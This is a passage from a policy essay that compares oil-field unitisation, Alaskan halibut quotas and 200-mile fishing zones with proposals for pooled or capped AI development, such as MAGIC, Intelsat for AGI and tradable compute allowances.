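The settlement came about almost by accident. BP was buying ARCO, and Phillips Petroleum was to take over ARCO's Alaskan business. ExxonMobil sued to block the sale to Phillips, claiming a right of first refusal under a 1964 agreement, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP Amoco, ExxonMobil, Phillips realign Alaska interests*. The companies used the talks over that lawsuit to settle their other disputes too. Under the agreement BP Amoco (2000) announced, each of the three took a single share of the whole field, and BP became sole operator. Phillips's chief executive had expected this to take several years, but it took about six weeks.

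By a rough calculation, the new shares match what the three companies would have received if the oil rim counted as a little under a third of the field and the gas cap as a little over two thirds. So they had in effect agreed on the exchange rate between oil and gas that they had failed to agree on in 1977, though the deal included other trades. For instance, BP held only about 7 percent of Point Thomson, a unit farther east, and Nelson, in *Prudhoe ownership aligned; BP named operator*, reports a plan for BP to move towards a 45 to 55 split there with ExxonMobil.

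The threat of compulsion may have helped. Alaska's regulator had been considering whether to force the owners into a single set of shares, and Smith thought they feared risking everything on one ruling. But the threat alone had not produced agreement before 2000, when the owners also had a merger, a lawsuit and other assets to trade.

After BP took over on 1 July 2000, the owners began working together more closely. In an interview for *BP continues to develop the Prudhoe Bay oilfield* (Bailey 2001), the field manager credited the settlement with getting work moving on several small neighbouring fields. Outsiders' access to information was less certain. Petroleum News reported that in 2002 Alaska's government insisted the law required it to publish the settlement, and that BP objected on behalf of the owners. Matched shares lead the owners to watch the operator, but give them no reason to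 inform anyone else.

### Revising the shares

In the American units described earlier, owners set their shares once and kept them. Many North Sea contracts allow a later revision, called redetermination. GEO ExPro's *Who Owns the Oil?* explains that a new survey, a drilling programme or a set date can trigger one. If the owners disagree, an outside expert decides.

Under the "pendulum" method, the expert works out a figure and must then choose the owner's proposal closest to it. Suppose one owner claims 60 percent, the other offers 45, and the expert's figure is 54. The first owner gets 60, because 60 is six points away and 45 is nine. If the first owner had claimed 70, the expert would have had to choose 45, so the method discourages exaggeration. It works best with two parties, since more proposals give more scope for manipulation.

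Owners find it easier to sign early, before anyone knows which land holds the most oil, if they can revise their shares later. But they then argue again, sometimes for years, and the process produces no extra oil. On a large field, a single percentage point can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At the Balmoral field, a company whose share went up took legal action because it wanted a smaller one. Oil prices were low, and a bigger share of the revenue came with a bigger share of the costs. Some later North Sea agreements fixed the shares for good.

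An AI project would probably need to revise the shares, because members' abilities could change within months. If the new shares depended on how many chips each member owned, members would buy chips before every revision, just as firms drilled wells at Yates to get larger quotas.

### Proposals for a single AI project

The most restrictive plan, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would give one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Member governments would make cloud computing companies block any training run above a set size, and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside. The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build more capable ones only when it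 could show these were safe. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computing power, so that no outside rival could pressure it to move faster.

A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva, where European states share equipment that few could afford alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for something like it in 2017. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used the phrase in February 2025 for a plan to finance large computing centres open to many researchers and companies. Members that share computers can still race each other unless they also agree to stop training frontier models elsewhere, just as oil companies that share a pipeline can still race to pump from their own wells.

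Other proposals would unite only one side. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe how such a project might work, but they oppose it and would prefer that countries build the means for a joint halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a wider version in which the United States and its allies would pool public and private money for the largest computing clusters.

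The most detailed plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes its history. The founding countries signed the agreement in 1964, two years after Congress committed the United States to the idea. Each country's share of the vote was based on its use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, but important decisions also needed some allied votes. An American company managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them later, and from 1973 its share of the vote could not exceed 40 percent.

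Intelsat shows that governments can quickly set up a joint project around a technology with commercial and strategic value. It is weaker evidence that they can end a race. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so Intelsat did not have to persuade an equal competitor to stop. China's AI developers are much closer to America's in technology than Europe's satellite makers were.

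MacAskill turned the model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity in "Intelsat for AGI", and eight allies would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that kept the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would not train frontier models outside the project without permission.

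OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the nearest thing to a merger clause at an AI company. It promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This resembles the trigger in an oil unit, but engineers can measure a ratio of gas to oil, whereas OpenAI would judge for itself how close its rival was and whether they shared the same values. The charter leaves the terms of the help to later agreements. In November 2026, OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google on new models.

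None of these plans has produced a working joint project. The companies' 2026 commitments leave each of them to build its own models. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says in its introduction that its contributors do not expect to pursue most of this work further. MacAskill published a draft anyway because he thought some event might suddenly change political opinion, and governments would then need a plan at short notice.

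### The proposals beside an oil unit

| | Oil unit | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | US national project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates | Usually the largest owner | One secure laboratory, or fewer than ten linked ones | AI companies under contract | The US government |
| What members share | Oil and costs | Research results and later economic gains | Costs, profits and votes | Undecided |
| How holdouts come in | Majority vote and a regulator's order, where the law allows | A ban on large training runs, and chip controls | Profits and AI products for countries that comply, loss of AI trade for the rest | An open question for Barnett and Scher |
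| Who checks the operator | The other owners and a state regulator | Member governments and a monitoring agency | A board of member countries, with kill switches for the founders | American institutions |
| How a member leaves | The contract covers adding and dropping members | No terms | No terms | No separate members |

A national project least resembles a unit. It might absorb every American developer and still leave China's outside. It would then be a partial unit like those at Slaughter, and a race would continue across the boundary. MAGIC would cover the whole field, but only if nearly every country with advanced chips enforced the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether that is politically feasible.

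Intelsat for AGI has the clearest voting rule. Ordinary decisions require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, require two thirds of the vote. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If they and private investors bought the whole 23 percent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 voting points, or 67.5 percent, and could pass major decisions alone too. MacAskill's outline prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty at the end omits that condition, which the allies would want restored.

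All the proposals are weakest on what happens when a member leaves. An oil company that left a unit could not take the reservoir with it. Intelsat had a similar advantage because it owned the satellites. Under its operating agreement, a member's financial interest was its investment share of the organisation's value, and the shares changed when a member withdrew. An AI project could pay off a departing member in the same way, but the member's researchers would go home knowing how the system worked. Hausenloy and colleagues propose barring scientists from similar work after they leave and imprisoning those who leak secrets. It is hard to see how the project could enforce either rule against a government that had withdrawn.

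### What pooling could gain and what it could cost

One argument for pooling AI development is that it would reduce waste. Several companies train similar models on separate clusters, much as BP and ARCO ran separate warehouses and maintenance systems on one field. A single developer could also stop when a test went badly without losing the market to a rival. Forethought considers this the main benefit and argues that even a pause of a few months could be very valuable at a critical moment.

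But some duplication in AI is useful, unlike the 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas. A second research group may find a safer method or notice a flaw that the first one missed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a small network of laboratories as a compromise, though it would be harder to secure than a single project. Rival companies also have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. A monopoly would remove that check, and its secrecy would make outside inspection harder.

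Pooling could also make AI arrive sooner. MacAskill's project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and governments would help with power stations and planning permission. He accepts that this would speed up development, but he is betting that a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down later without being overtaken.

Oil units give that bet only limited support. A sole owner of a reservoir pumps slowly because fast pumping wastes its own oil. Matched shares give each member the same interest as the unit, but they don't give the unit a reason to avoid harming people outside it. An AI monopoly would therefore slow down only if the people in charge believed the danger was real and were willing to give up some of the gains. They could no longer use the fear of being overtaken by a competitor as an excuse not to slow down.

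States left out of the project might use force to stop it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual argument for a national project, that the first country with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, China or Russia would see the project as a threat to its own survival and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. The paper adds that the same system would give whoever controlled it great power at home, perhaps too much for democracy to survive. Someone who doubts that the military advantage would be so large can also doubt the risk of war, but then has less reason to want the project.

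Barnett and Scher similarly rate a US national project low on the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, because one government could guard the technology, but high on the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for an institute that campaigns for a halt. An international project would reduce some of these dangers by giving several governments a veto, but it would be slower to decide and harder to keep secure, as Forethought admits.

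### Dividing control

Oil is easy to divide once the owners have agreed on the shares. A company with 26.7 percent of a field can receive 26.7 percent of the barrels, and what it does with them hardly affects the others. The profits of an AI project would be just as easy to divide. Broad international ownership of AI companies' stock would also spread the profits, while leaving the companies in charge.

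Control of a powerful AI system can't be divided the way oil from a shared field can. The project either releases a model or doesn't, and a country that loses the vote gets no share of the outcome it wanted. MacAskill's treaty tries to spread control by technical means. The project would encrypt the finished model and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. Half the computing power would be in the United States, but every founder could switch the data centres off. These measures divide the power to block use of the system among the members. They would help much less if the members wanted the system to do different things, or if one of them copied the model before the others noticed.

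The members would probably join for different reasons, some for the profits, some for protection against a rival and some mainly to prevent an accident. Smith and Libecap argue that a field with both oil and gas may have no unit plan that suits every owner, and a project whose members have such different aims may have the same problem. Governments in a hurry might sign separate bargains over commercial and military uses, with different shares in each, as the companies at Prudhoe Bay did for oil and gas. They would reach agreement sooner, but the country with the larger military share would want to use the project's computing power for weapons, while its partners would want it for products they could sell.

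## Catch limits, individual quotas and the end of the race to fish

Fishing boats seldom merge into a single operation the way oil companies do in a unit. Instead, governments usually set a total catch limit, the most that a whole fleet may land from a stock in a season. A limit can protect the fish without ending the race to fish, because a faster boat can still take more of the permitted catch. Many governments have therefore divided the limit into individual quotas, also called catch shares. Each quota gives one fisher or vessel a secure share of the total, and holders can often sell it.

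### Halibut off Alaska before 1995

A joint commission of the United States and Canada sets the yearly limit for Pacific halibut. Until 1995 almost anyone could join the Alaskan fishery. The gear, a long line of baited hooks anchored to the seabed, was cheap and fitted nearly any boat. Hartley and Fina's *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* counts 2,744 boat owners who fished for halibut in 1985 and 4,206 in 1990, a rise of 53 percent, while the catch rose by only 17 percent.

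Managers shortened the season to keep this growing fleet within the limit. By the early 1990s, thousands of boats were catching the year's halibut in two or three 24-hour openings (Knapp 1997, *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*). Seasons shrank even in years when the limit held steady or rose, so the cause was not that fish were running out. The fleet still sometimes exceeded the limit because managers could not track such a fast catch.

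Racing caused the damage. Managers set the dates of openings well in advance, so crews went out whatever the weather. They put down more hooks than they could haul in during one opening and abandoned the rest. In 1990 they lost about $2 million worth of gear, and the abandoned hooks killed at least 2 million pounds of halibut, equal to nearly 4 percent of that year's catch. Processors received almost all the fish at once and had to freeze most of it.

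The oversized fleet was less wasteful than it looks, because few of these boats sat idle for the rest of the year. About 70 percent of the owners also landed other species, and halibut brought in less than a quarter of their revenue.

### Why a secure share slows the boats

Suppose ten boats are allowed to land a total of 1,000 tonnes in a season, and fish sell for $2,000 a tonne. Each boat catches 10 tonnes a day, so the season closes after ten days, when each has landed 100 tonnes. One owner spends $50,000 a season on a bigger engine and better gear, which double the boat's catch to 20 tonnes a day. The season now closes after about nine days. The faster boat lands 182 tonnes and the others land 91 each. The faster boat's owner is about $114,000 better off after paying for the equipment.

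The other nine owners have the same reason to upgrade. Once they all have, the season lasts five days, each boat lands 100 tonnes again, and the fleet spends $500,000 a season without landing any more fish. An owner who went back to the old gear would save $50,000 but land only 53 tonnes, losing almost $95,000 worth of fish. The stock is no worse off, because the fleet still lands 1,000 tonnes.

If each boat instead has a quota of 100 tonnes, the faster gear no longer brings in any extra fish, so an owner will buy it only if it cuts other costs by more than $50,000. Owners can also trade quota. If one spends $800 to catch a tonne and another spends $1,200, the second can lease their 100 tonnes to the first for $1,000 a tonne, and each gains $20,000. The fleet then needs one boat fewer. That boat's crew lose their jobs, and neither owner has to compensate them.

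Owners still have a reason to cheat under quotas. An owner who secretly lands an extra tonne gains $2,000, while all ten owners share the harm to the stock, so someone has to count the catch.

In Alaska, a fisher's annual allowance is the total catch limit multiplied by the fisher's fraction of all quota shares. Ignoring the division of the fishery into areas, someone with a thousandth of the shares could have landed about 37,400 pounds in 1995 and 58,400 in 1999, after the limit had risen. Holders therefore gain when the stock grows. In 1986, New Zealand issued quotas as fixed tonnages, and it had to buy some back when it wanted to reduce the catch. In 1990, it switched to percentages.

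### What changed in Alaska and British Columbia

The table compares the Alaskan halibut fishery before and after individual quotas began in 1995. The crew numbers are estimates, and the counts of deaths and rescues also cover boats fishing for sablefish, which came under quotas at the same time. The averages are calculated from figures in Hartley and Fina.

| | Before quotas | After quotas |
|---|---|---|
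| Season | Two or three 24-hour openings | 245 days |
| Boats landing halibut | 3,450 (1994) | 1,613 (1999) |
| Active crew members | 10,500 (1994) | 3,200 (1999) |
| Deaths a year | 2 (1992 to 1994) | 1.2 (1995 to 1999) |
| Search and rescue missions a year | 28 (1992 to 1994) | 10 (1995 to 1999) |
| Lost halibut gear | About $2 million (1990) | Negligible |
| Average price per pound at the dock | $1.38 (1992 to 1994) | $1.91 (1995 to 1998) |

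The clearest result is the longer season, which came immediately. The fall in deaths is too small to prove much by itself. The fall in rescues is more convincing, especially since Hartley and Fina estimate that crew members made about as many halibut trips in total in 1999 as in 1994. There were fewer crew members, but each made more trips, and they could wait for good weather.

The effect of quotas on price is harder to interpret. Halibut had already reached $2.00 a pound in 1991, before quotas, and fell to $1.27 in 1998, after quotas were introduced. In *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues compared Alaskan halibut with a weighted mix of other American fisheries. They estimated that quotas raised the price by 22 cents a pound, or 21 percent, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

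British Columbia divided its halibut catch among vessels in 1991, while the Alaskans were still racing for the same species. Earlier research cited by Birkenbach and colleagues found that the share of the catch that wholesalers there sold fresh rose from 42 to 94 percent. The price premium for Canadian halibut over Alaskan halibut grew from 15 to 70 percent. Some of that gain probably depended on the Alaskans' continued racing, which left the Canadians with little competition in the fresh market for most of the year. One Alaskan told Knapp after 1995 that "we can now compete with Canadians".

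### Thirty-nine American fisheries

Halibut was an extreme case, so it cannot show what quotas usually do. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted quotas with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the two changed. This helps separate the effect of quotas from changes in the weather, the market or the stock. EDF, an environmental group that supports catch shares, cites an average increase from 63 to 245 fishing days in *Sharing the catch means more for everyone*, but that figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no controls.

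The economists measured racing with the Gini coefficient, a statistic better known from research on income inequality. It is zero if a fleet lands the same amount every month and approaches one as landings are concentrated in fewer months. A fleet that landed everything in one month would score 0.92, and one that spread its catch evenly over eight months would score 0.33. A negative effect on the coefficient therefore means a longer season.

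On average, quotas lengthened seasons. The later price study lists estimates for individual fisheries, with negative values indicating longer seasons. The estimates were −0.14 for Alaskan halibut, −0.35 for Atlantic scallops and −0.52 for tilefish in the Gulf of Mexico. Seasons lengthened by a statistically significant amount in at least 18 of the 39 fisheries. They shortened by a statistically significant amount in at least seven, including New England haddock (+0.11) and yellowtail flounder (+0.13).

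These exceptions tended to be cheaper species that boats caught alongside more valuable ones. Birkenbach's *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018) offers an explanation. A boat can't pursue every species at once, so when its owner spreads the valuable catch over the year to get better prices, the boat may catch the cheaper fish in a short burst. Norwegian data supported this prediction. The explanation fits haddock less well, because haddock is fairly valuable and its price rose even as its season shrank.

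Longer seasons did not reliably raise prices either. When Birkenbach and colleagues compared 29 of the fisheries with a world index of fish prices, 20 showed gains, 12 of them statistically significant. Using the method they applied to halibut above, they found significant gains in two of 36 fisheries and significant losses in three. All three losses were among Gulf of Mexico groupers, where the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened three months after quotas were introduced. Halibut and sablefish accounted for much of the estimated total gain. The evidence that quotas slow the race is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they raise the value of each fish.

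### Whether quotas save the stock

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had individual quotas by the end. It counts a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its previous maximum. By 2003 about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition, and the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

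Fisheries that adopted quotas may have been healthier to begin with, so the researchers compared fisheries in similar ecosystems or with similar species, and looked for a benefit that grew with each year under quotas. They found a benefit of about half a percentage point a year, roughly the rate at which collapse was spreading among the other fisheries. They calculated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, only 9 percent would have been in collapse by 2003.

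The main criticism is that catches are a poor measure of how many fish are left. A catch can fall because managers have cut the limit to let a stock recover. Costello and colleagues accepted that a direct measure of the stock would be better, but no worldwide database of such measures existed. They argued that their definition counts too many collapses, which makes it harder to detect a benefit from quotas. That defence works only if the errors are about equally common with and without quotas.

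Fish stocks may not be larger under individual quotas. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) review North American research in which the main effect of quotas was to make fisheries less variable from year to year. Steadier catches would less often fall below a tenth of their peak, even if there were no more fish in the sea. The same review cites a study in which some stocks grew after quotas were introduced and others shrank. Some of the benefit may also come from the total catch limit rather than from dividing it into individual quotas. Every fishery with individual quotas has a total limit, because each quota is a share of it, while many of the fisheries they are compared with may have had no effective limit.

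Isaksen and Richter (2019), in *Tragedy, Property Rights, and the Commons*, retested the claim with methods meant to account for governments not adopting quotas at random. They too found that property rights make collapse less likely. The effect was stronger where holders could sell their rights, the country protected ownership well, and the species was valuable and bred quickly. This supports a weaker version of Costello's result, in which quotas seem to help stocks in favourable conditions but are not a general solution to overfishing.

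### Who received the shares and who lost access

Alaska gave its quota shares away because federal law at the time forbade charging for them. Only people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990 qualified. The size of each share depended on the best five years of catches since 1984. Officials ignored catches after 1990 so that nobody could enter the fishery just to earn quota. Even so, Hartley and Fina report that many people had brought boats into the fishery earlier because they expected some kind of restriction and wanted a record of fishing.

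Crew members received no quota because officials wanted to reward people who had risked their own money, and because no reliable records showed who had worked on which boat. Crew members who had spent years in the fishery then had to buy quota from boat owners, who had received it free.

Recipients' opinions of the new system depended on how much quota they had received. In a 1996 survey, Knapp found that 29 percent of quota holders were clearly positive about it and 34 percent clearly negative.

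| Holder's yearly allowance | Positive, percent | Mixed, percent | Negative, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pounds | 18 | 30 | 52 |
| 10,000 to 19,999 pounds | 49 | 39 | 11 |
| Over 50,000 pounds | 85 | 10 | 5 |

Only 121 people gave usable comments, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is strong. At the end of 1995, about a tenth of the holders owned 62 percent of the shares.

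Alaska tried to prevent a few companies from taking over. In most areas nobody could own more than 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the shares, and most later buyers had to be experienced fishers who stayed on board while the boat caught their quota. Officials also reserved part of the catch for villages along the Bering Sea and in the Aleutian Islands. These rules kept the fleet too large. By Hartley and Fina's rough estimate, it was still up to five times larger than it needed to be in 1999.

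The protections weakened over time. Boat owners who had received the original shares could hire a skipper to catch their quota, and the portion of the halibut catch taken by hired skippers rose from 13 percent in 1995 to 46 percent in 2010. These figures come from Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski's twenty-year review, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*. The quota holder typically kept half or more of the revenue, and the skipper paid the crew and running costs from the rest. By 2014 the number of halibut boats had fallen by 73 percent. The review also found unequal effects on coastal communities, partly because buyers of fresh fish preferred ports with good transport links.

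Crew members who kept their jobs and met with the reviewers said that their earnings had become steadier and generally higher, although owners now had more power to bargain down the crew's percentage. The review found that newcomers held most of the quota by about 2010, but they were entering the fishery much more slowly than in the early years, as the price of quota rose.

That price had become a serious barrier. The head of an Alaskan fishers' association put it at $60 a pound in Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). A pound of quota lets its owner catch roughly a pound of fish every year if the catch limit stays the same. Halibut sold at the dock for $4.86 a pound in 2010, according to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*. At that dock price, a buyer would need more than twelve years of sales to recover the purchase price, even without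 counting fuel and crew.

Elsewhere the race sometimes continued in another form. *Big Business Take Over of US Fisheries* (1995) describes clam boats on the Atlantic coast that still went out in bad weather after quotas were introduced, because they were competing to supply buyers. It also says that a third of the people in that fishery lost their jobs within two years. The report was written as part of a campaign, but its point about competition is plausible, because a quota doesn't guarantee a buyer for the catch.

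### Disputes in New Zealand and Iceland

New Zealand's government removed many part-time fishers from the industry shortly before it introduced quotas, and then allocated shares according to past catches. Many of them were Māori, and an 1840 treaty with the British Crown had guaranteed Māori fishing rights. Māori groups went to court and in 1987 stopped the government from issuing more quota. Under a 1992 settlement, the government paid for Māori to buy half of Sealord, a major fishing company, and promised them 20 percent of the quota for any species it later added to the system. In return, Māori gave up further claims to commercial fishing rights.

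Iceland gave free fishing quotas to boats that were active in the early 1980s, although its law described the fish as the common property of the nation. People disagreed over whether this privilege should last forever. Two fishermen without quota of their own asked for some, and when officials refused, they fished anyway and a court convicted them. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee sided with the fishermen. Most of its members accepted that Iceland could limit fishing, but they saw no reasonable grounds for letting the original recipients keep, sell or rent out a permanent advantage.

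Iceland replied that the original recipients had invested in the industry and that anybody could buy or rent quota. Defenders of quotas also point out that many current holders paid full price, so taking quota from them would punish the wrong people. Szymkowiak and colleagues describe the same difficulty in Alaska, where the first generation of holders can collect most of the gain when they sell their quota. Iceland kept its quotas, but it charges holders a fee and in 2009 opened a summer fishery to small boats without quota. A government that wants the public to share the gain can do this much more easily by charging holders from the start.

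### Tradable allowances for training AI

The economist Francis Christy suggested individual fishing quotas more than 40 years before *Slowing the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared them to cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total pollution and lets companies trade permits. A regulator could apply the same design to AI by limiting the total computing power developers use each year to train frontier models, dividing that total into allowances and letting companies trade them. A broader version would cover all the computing power in large data centres, including what companies use to run finished models.

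Individual allowances would work better than a shared cap. If the regulator stopped all training once developers had used up the year's total, developers would rush to train in January, much as the halibut fleet rushed into each opening. A developer with its own allowance could take more time over a training run and test the model before continuing.

But a fisher with a quota can land the fish in October instead of March without losing them to anyone, while a developer that releases a model late may lose customers. Suppose two developers have equal allowances of computing power and sell to a market worth $10 billion a year. If they release equally good models together, each earns $5 billion. If one releases six months before the other, it has the market to itself for half the year and earns $7.5 billion, while its rival earns $2.5 billion. Being first is still worth an extra $2.5 billion,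 even with equal allowances. Dividing up the computing power secures each developer's supply of an input, but the developers still race for customers, as the clam boats did.

To remove this gain, a share would have to cover what developers are racing for. Developers could receive fixed percentages of their combined profits, as members of an oil unit receive fixed percentages of the oil, though that would require an antitrust exemption. Or a regulator could set common release dates, so that a developer that finished early had to wait for the others. Common dates would remove most of the commercial gain from speed, but they would not restrict how developers used new models internally and would do little to deter a government from racing for military superiority.

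Quotas also encourage holders to get more out of each unit, which may be undesirable in AI. Halibut fishers who could no longer catch more fish earned more by selling their catch fresh, which did not harm the stock. Developers with a fixed allowance of computing power would look for better training methods, and those methods would weaken the limit, as they would any other compute cap.

Trading creates a further problem. In a fishery, trade moves quota to boats that can catch the same fish more cheaply, but in AI it would tend to move computing power to the developer that could gain most from it, which might well be the leader. Alaska could cap each owner's share at around 1 percent because it had thousands of boats. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator would have to allow much larger shares, and one or two purchases could leave a single company far ahead. The regulator might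 do better to ban trading between developers, or to let them sell unused allowances only back to the regulator.

### Would limits protect the leading companies?

The halibut record partly supports the suspicion that limits on AI would protect the largest companies. People already in the fishery received a valuable right for free, those with the largest shares liked the system best, and newcomers had to pay more and more to join.

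The same record does not suggest that quotas were merely a scheme by established fishers. Before quotas began, fewer than half of the halibut captains preferred them, according to Knapp, and afterwards most of the smallest quota holders disliked them. Under quotas, the season also grew from a few days to eight months, and rescues fell by almost two thirds.

The fairness of an AI limit would depend a good deal on how allowances were first allocated. Free allowances based on past computing power would reward the companies that had raced hardest. The prospect of such a rule could also lead developers to buy more chips, as the prospect of restrictions drew boats into the halibut fishery. A regulator could reduce that incentive by using records from before anyone proposed the limit, as Alaska tried to do, but those records would still favour today's leaders.

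An auction would let the public collect the windfall, although the richest companies could outbid the rest. A regulator could also set aside allowances for newcomers and university research, much as Alaska set aside fish for villages, and it could make allowances temporary. American fishing quotas are a privilege rather than property, as the Congressional Research Service's *Individual Transferable Quotas in Fishery Management* explains, and Alaska's holders have no right to compensation if the government ends the programme. AI companies would defend permanent allowances, as small oil firms in Texas defended their per-well quotas.

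Under a fixed catch limit, a new fisher takes fish that somebody else would have caught, so letting in newcomers doesn't further reduce the stock. A new AI developer, however, may find better training methods and add to the pressure on everyone else to hurry, even if total computing power stays the same. A regulator therefore has a better reason to limit entry to AI development than Alaska had to limit entry to fishing. The leading companies also have a better excuse to keep newcomers out, so the case for restricting newcomers should rest on evidence from somebody other than their competitors.

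## Two-hundred-mile zones and the problem of rivals outside the law

Alaska's halibut quotas would have achieved little if foreign trawlers could have fished the same grounds without quotas. A government can divide a catch only where it has authority over every boat, and until the 1970s that authority usually ended 3 to 12 nautical miles from shore. Fish on the high seas beyond that limit belonged to whichever fleet caught them. Coastal states changed this by claiming the sea out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), and the first did so decades before any treaty allowed it.

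### How coastal states enclosed the sea

The first modern claim was mainly about oil. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed US control over the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to the coast. One reason he gave was that a deposit under the shelf often extends from one on land. A foreign driller offshore could therefore have drained American oil. Truman issued a more modest proclamation on fish the same day. It provided for conservation zones off the American coast, but where foreigners already fished, the United States would regulate only by agreement with their governments.

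In 1947 Chile and Peru went further than Truman and claimed the sea itself out to 200 miles, because their continental shelf is narrow and a claim like his would have given them little. Ecuador joined them in a 1952 declaration. Ecuador and Peru then seized American tuna boats for years. The US government did not recognise the claims and reimbursed the boats' owners for their fines, so the owners had little reason to keep their boats away.

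Iceland, which lived mostly on fish exports, extended its fishing limit to 4 miles in 1952, 12 in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. British trawlers had fished those waters for generations, and the last three extensions each led to a confrontation known as a Cod War. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. Icelandic patrol boats towed cutters that severed the trawlers' nets, and British and Icelandic ships rammed each other. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not unilaterally shut British boats out of the 50-mile zone. Iceland ignored the ruling and extended its limit to 200 miles the next year.

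Iceland won all three disputes although Britain had a far stronger navy. In the last one, Iceland broke off diplomatic relations and threatened to close a NATO base at Keflavík, from which the alliance tracked Soviet submarines. A deal in June 1976 let about 24 British trawlers at a time keep fishing off Iceland for six months, after which they had no right to fish there. The United States, Canada and Britain itself all claimed 200-mile zones in 1977.

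The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments signed in 1982, turned these claims into general law. It calls the area an exclusive economic zone. Four of its articles matter most for fishing:

- Article 56 gives the coastal state sovereign rights to exploit, conserve and manage the natural resources of the zone.
- Article 57 limits the zone to 200 nautical miles from the baselines along the coast.
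- Article 61 makes the coastal state set an allowable catch and protect stocks from overexploitation, using the best scientific evidence. It should aim for stocks that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year.
- Article 62 makes the coastal state work out how much its own fleet can catch, and give other states access to any surplus.

The rights are much firmer than the duties. A coastal state decides for itself both how much fish it can spare and how much its own boats can take, so it can always find that there is no surplus. Another article lets it refuse court review of those decisions.

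By the usual estimates, boats catch about nine tenths of the world's marine fish inside the zones, which cover less than half of the sea. The zones therefore let national governments regulate most of the race to fish without a world fishing authority. The convention came into force only in 1994, long after coastal states had taken control, so binding law mostly confirmed a change that governments had already forced on one another.

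### How Canada lost the northern cod

A government can use a zone to stop a race, but it may also just reserve the race for its own citizens. In 1968 boats caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland, and foreign trawlers took most of the catch. The catch had fallen below 140,000 tonnes by 1978, the year after Canada claimed its zone and expelled most of the foreign fleets.

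Canadians expected the fish to recover, so governments supported new boats and processing plants. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and 1980. The catch climbed back to about 270,000 tonnes in 1988. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but Canada didn't formally end it until 2024.

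The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that fishing alone had caused the collapse. They estimated that the spawning stock in 1992 was little more than 1 percent of its size thirty years earlier. Other researchers point to unusually cold water around 1990 and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Many Newfoundlanders blamed foreign trawlers, which still fished the edges of the Grand Banks, just outside the 200-mile line. Canadian scientists had also overestimated the stock for years.

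These explanations are compatible but not equally strong. The cod had survived cold periods before, and foreign boats took only a small part of the catch in the 1980s. Cold water may explain why the end came so quickly and why the stock took so long to recover. Nearly every account includes the high Canadian catch. Individual quotas did not prevent it, although the companies that ran the large offshore trawlers had held them since the early 1980s. Such quotas can make fishing more orderly, but they don't prevent depletion when the total catch allowed is too large.

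### Fish that cross the line

Some stocks swim between zones or into the high seas, where no coastal state has authority. In March 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters just beyond its zone. That August, governments adopted the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement to cover these stocks. It requires coastal states and fishing states to cooperate through regional organisations, and it reserves access to a regulated stock for countries that join the organisation or apply its rules. Members can board each other's vessels on the high seas. The agreement does not set how much fish each country should get.

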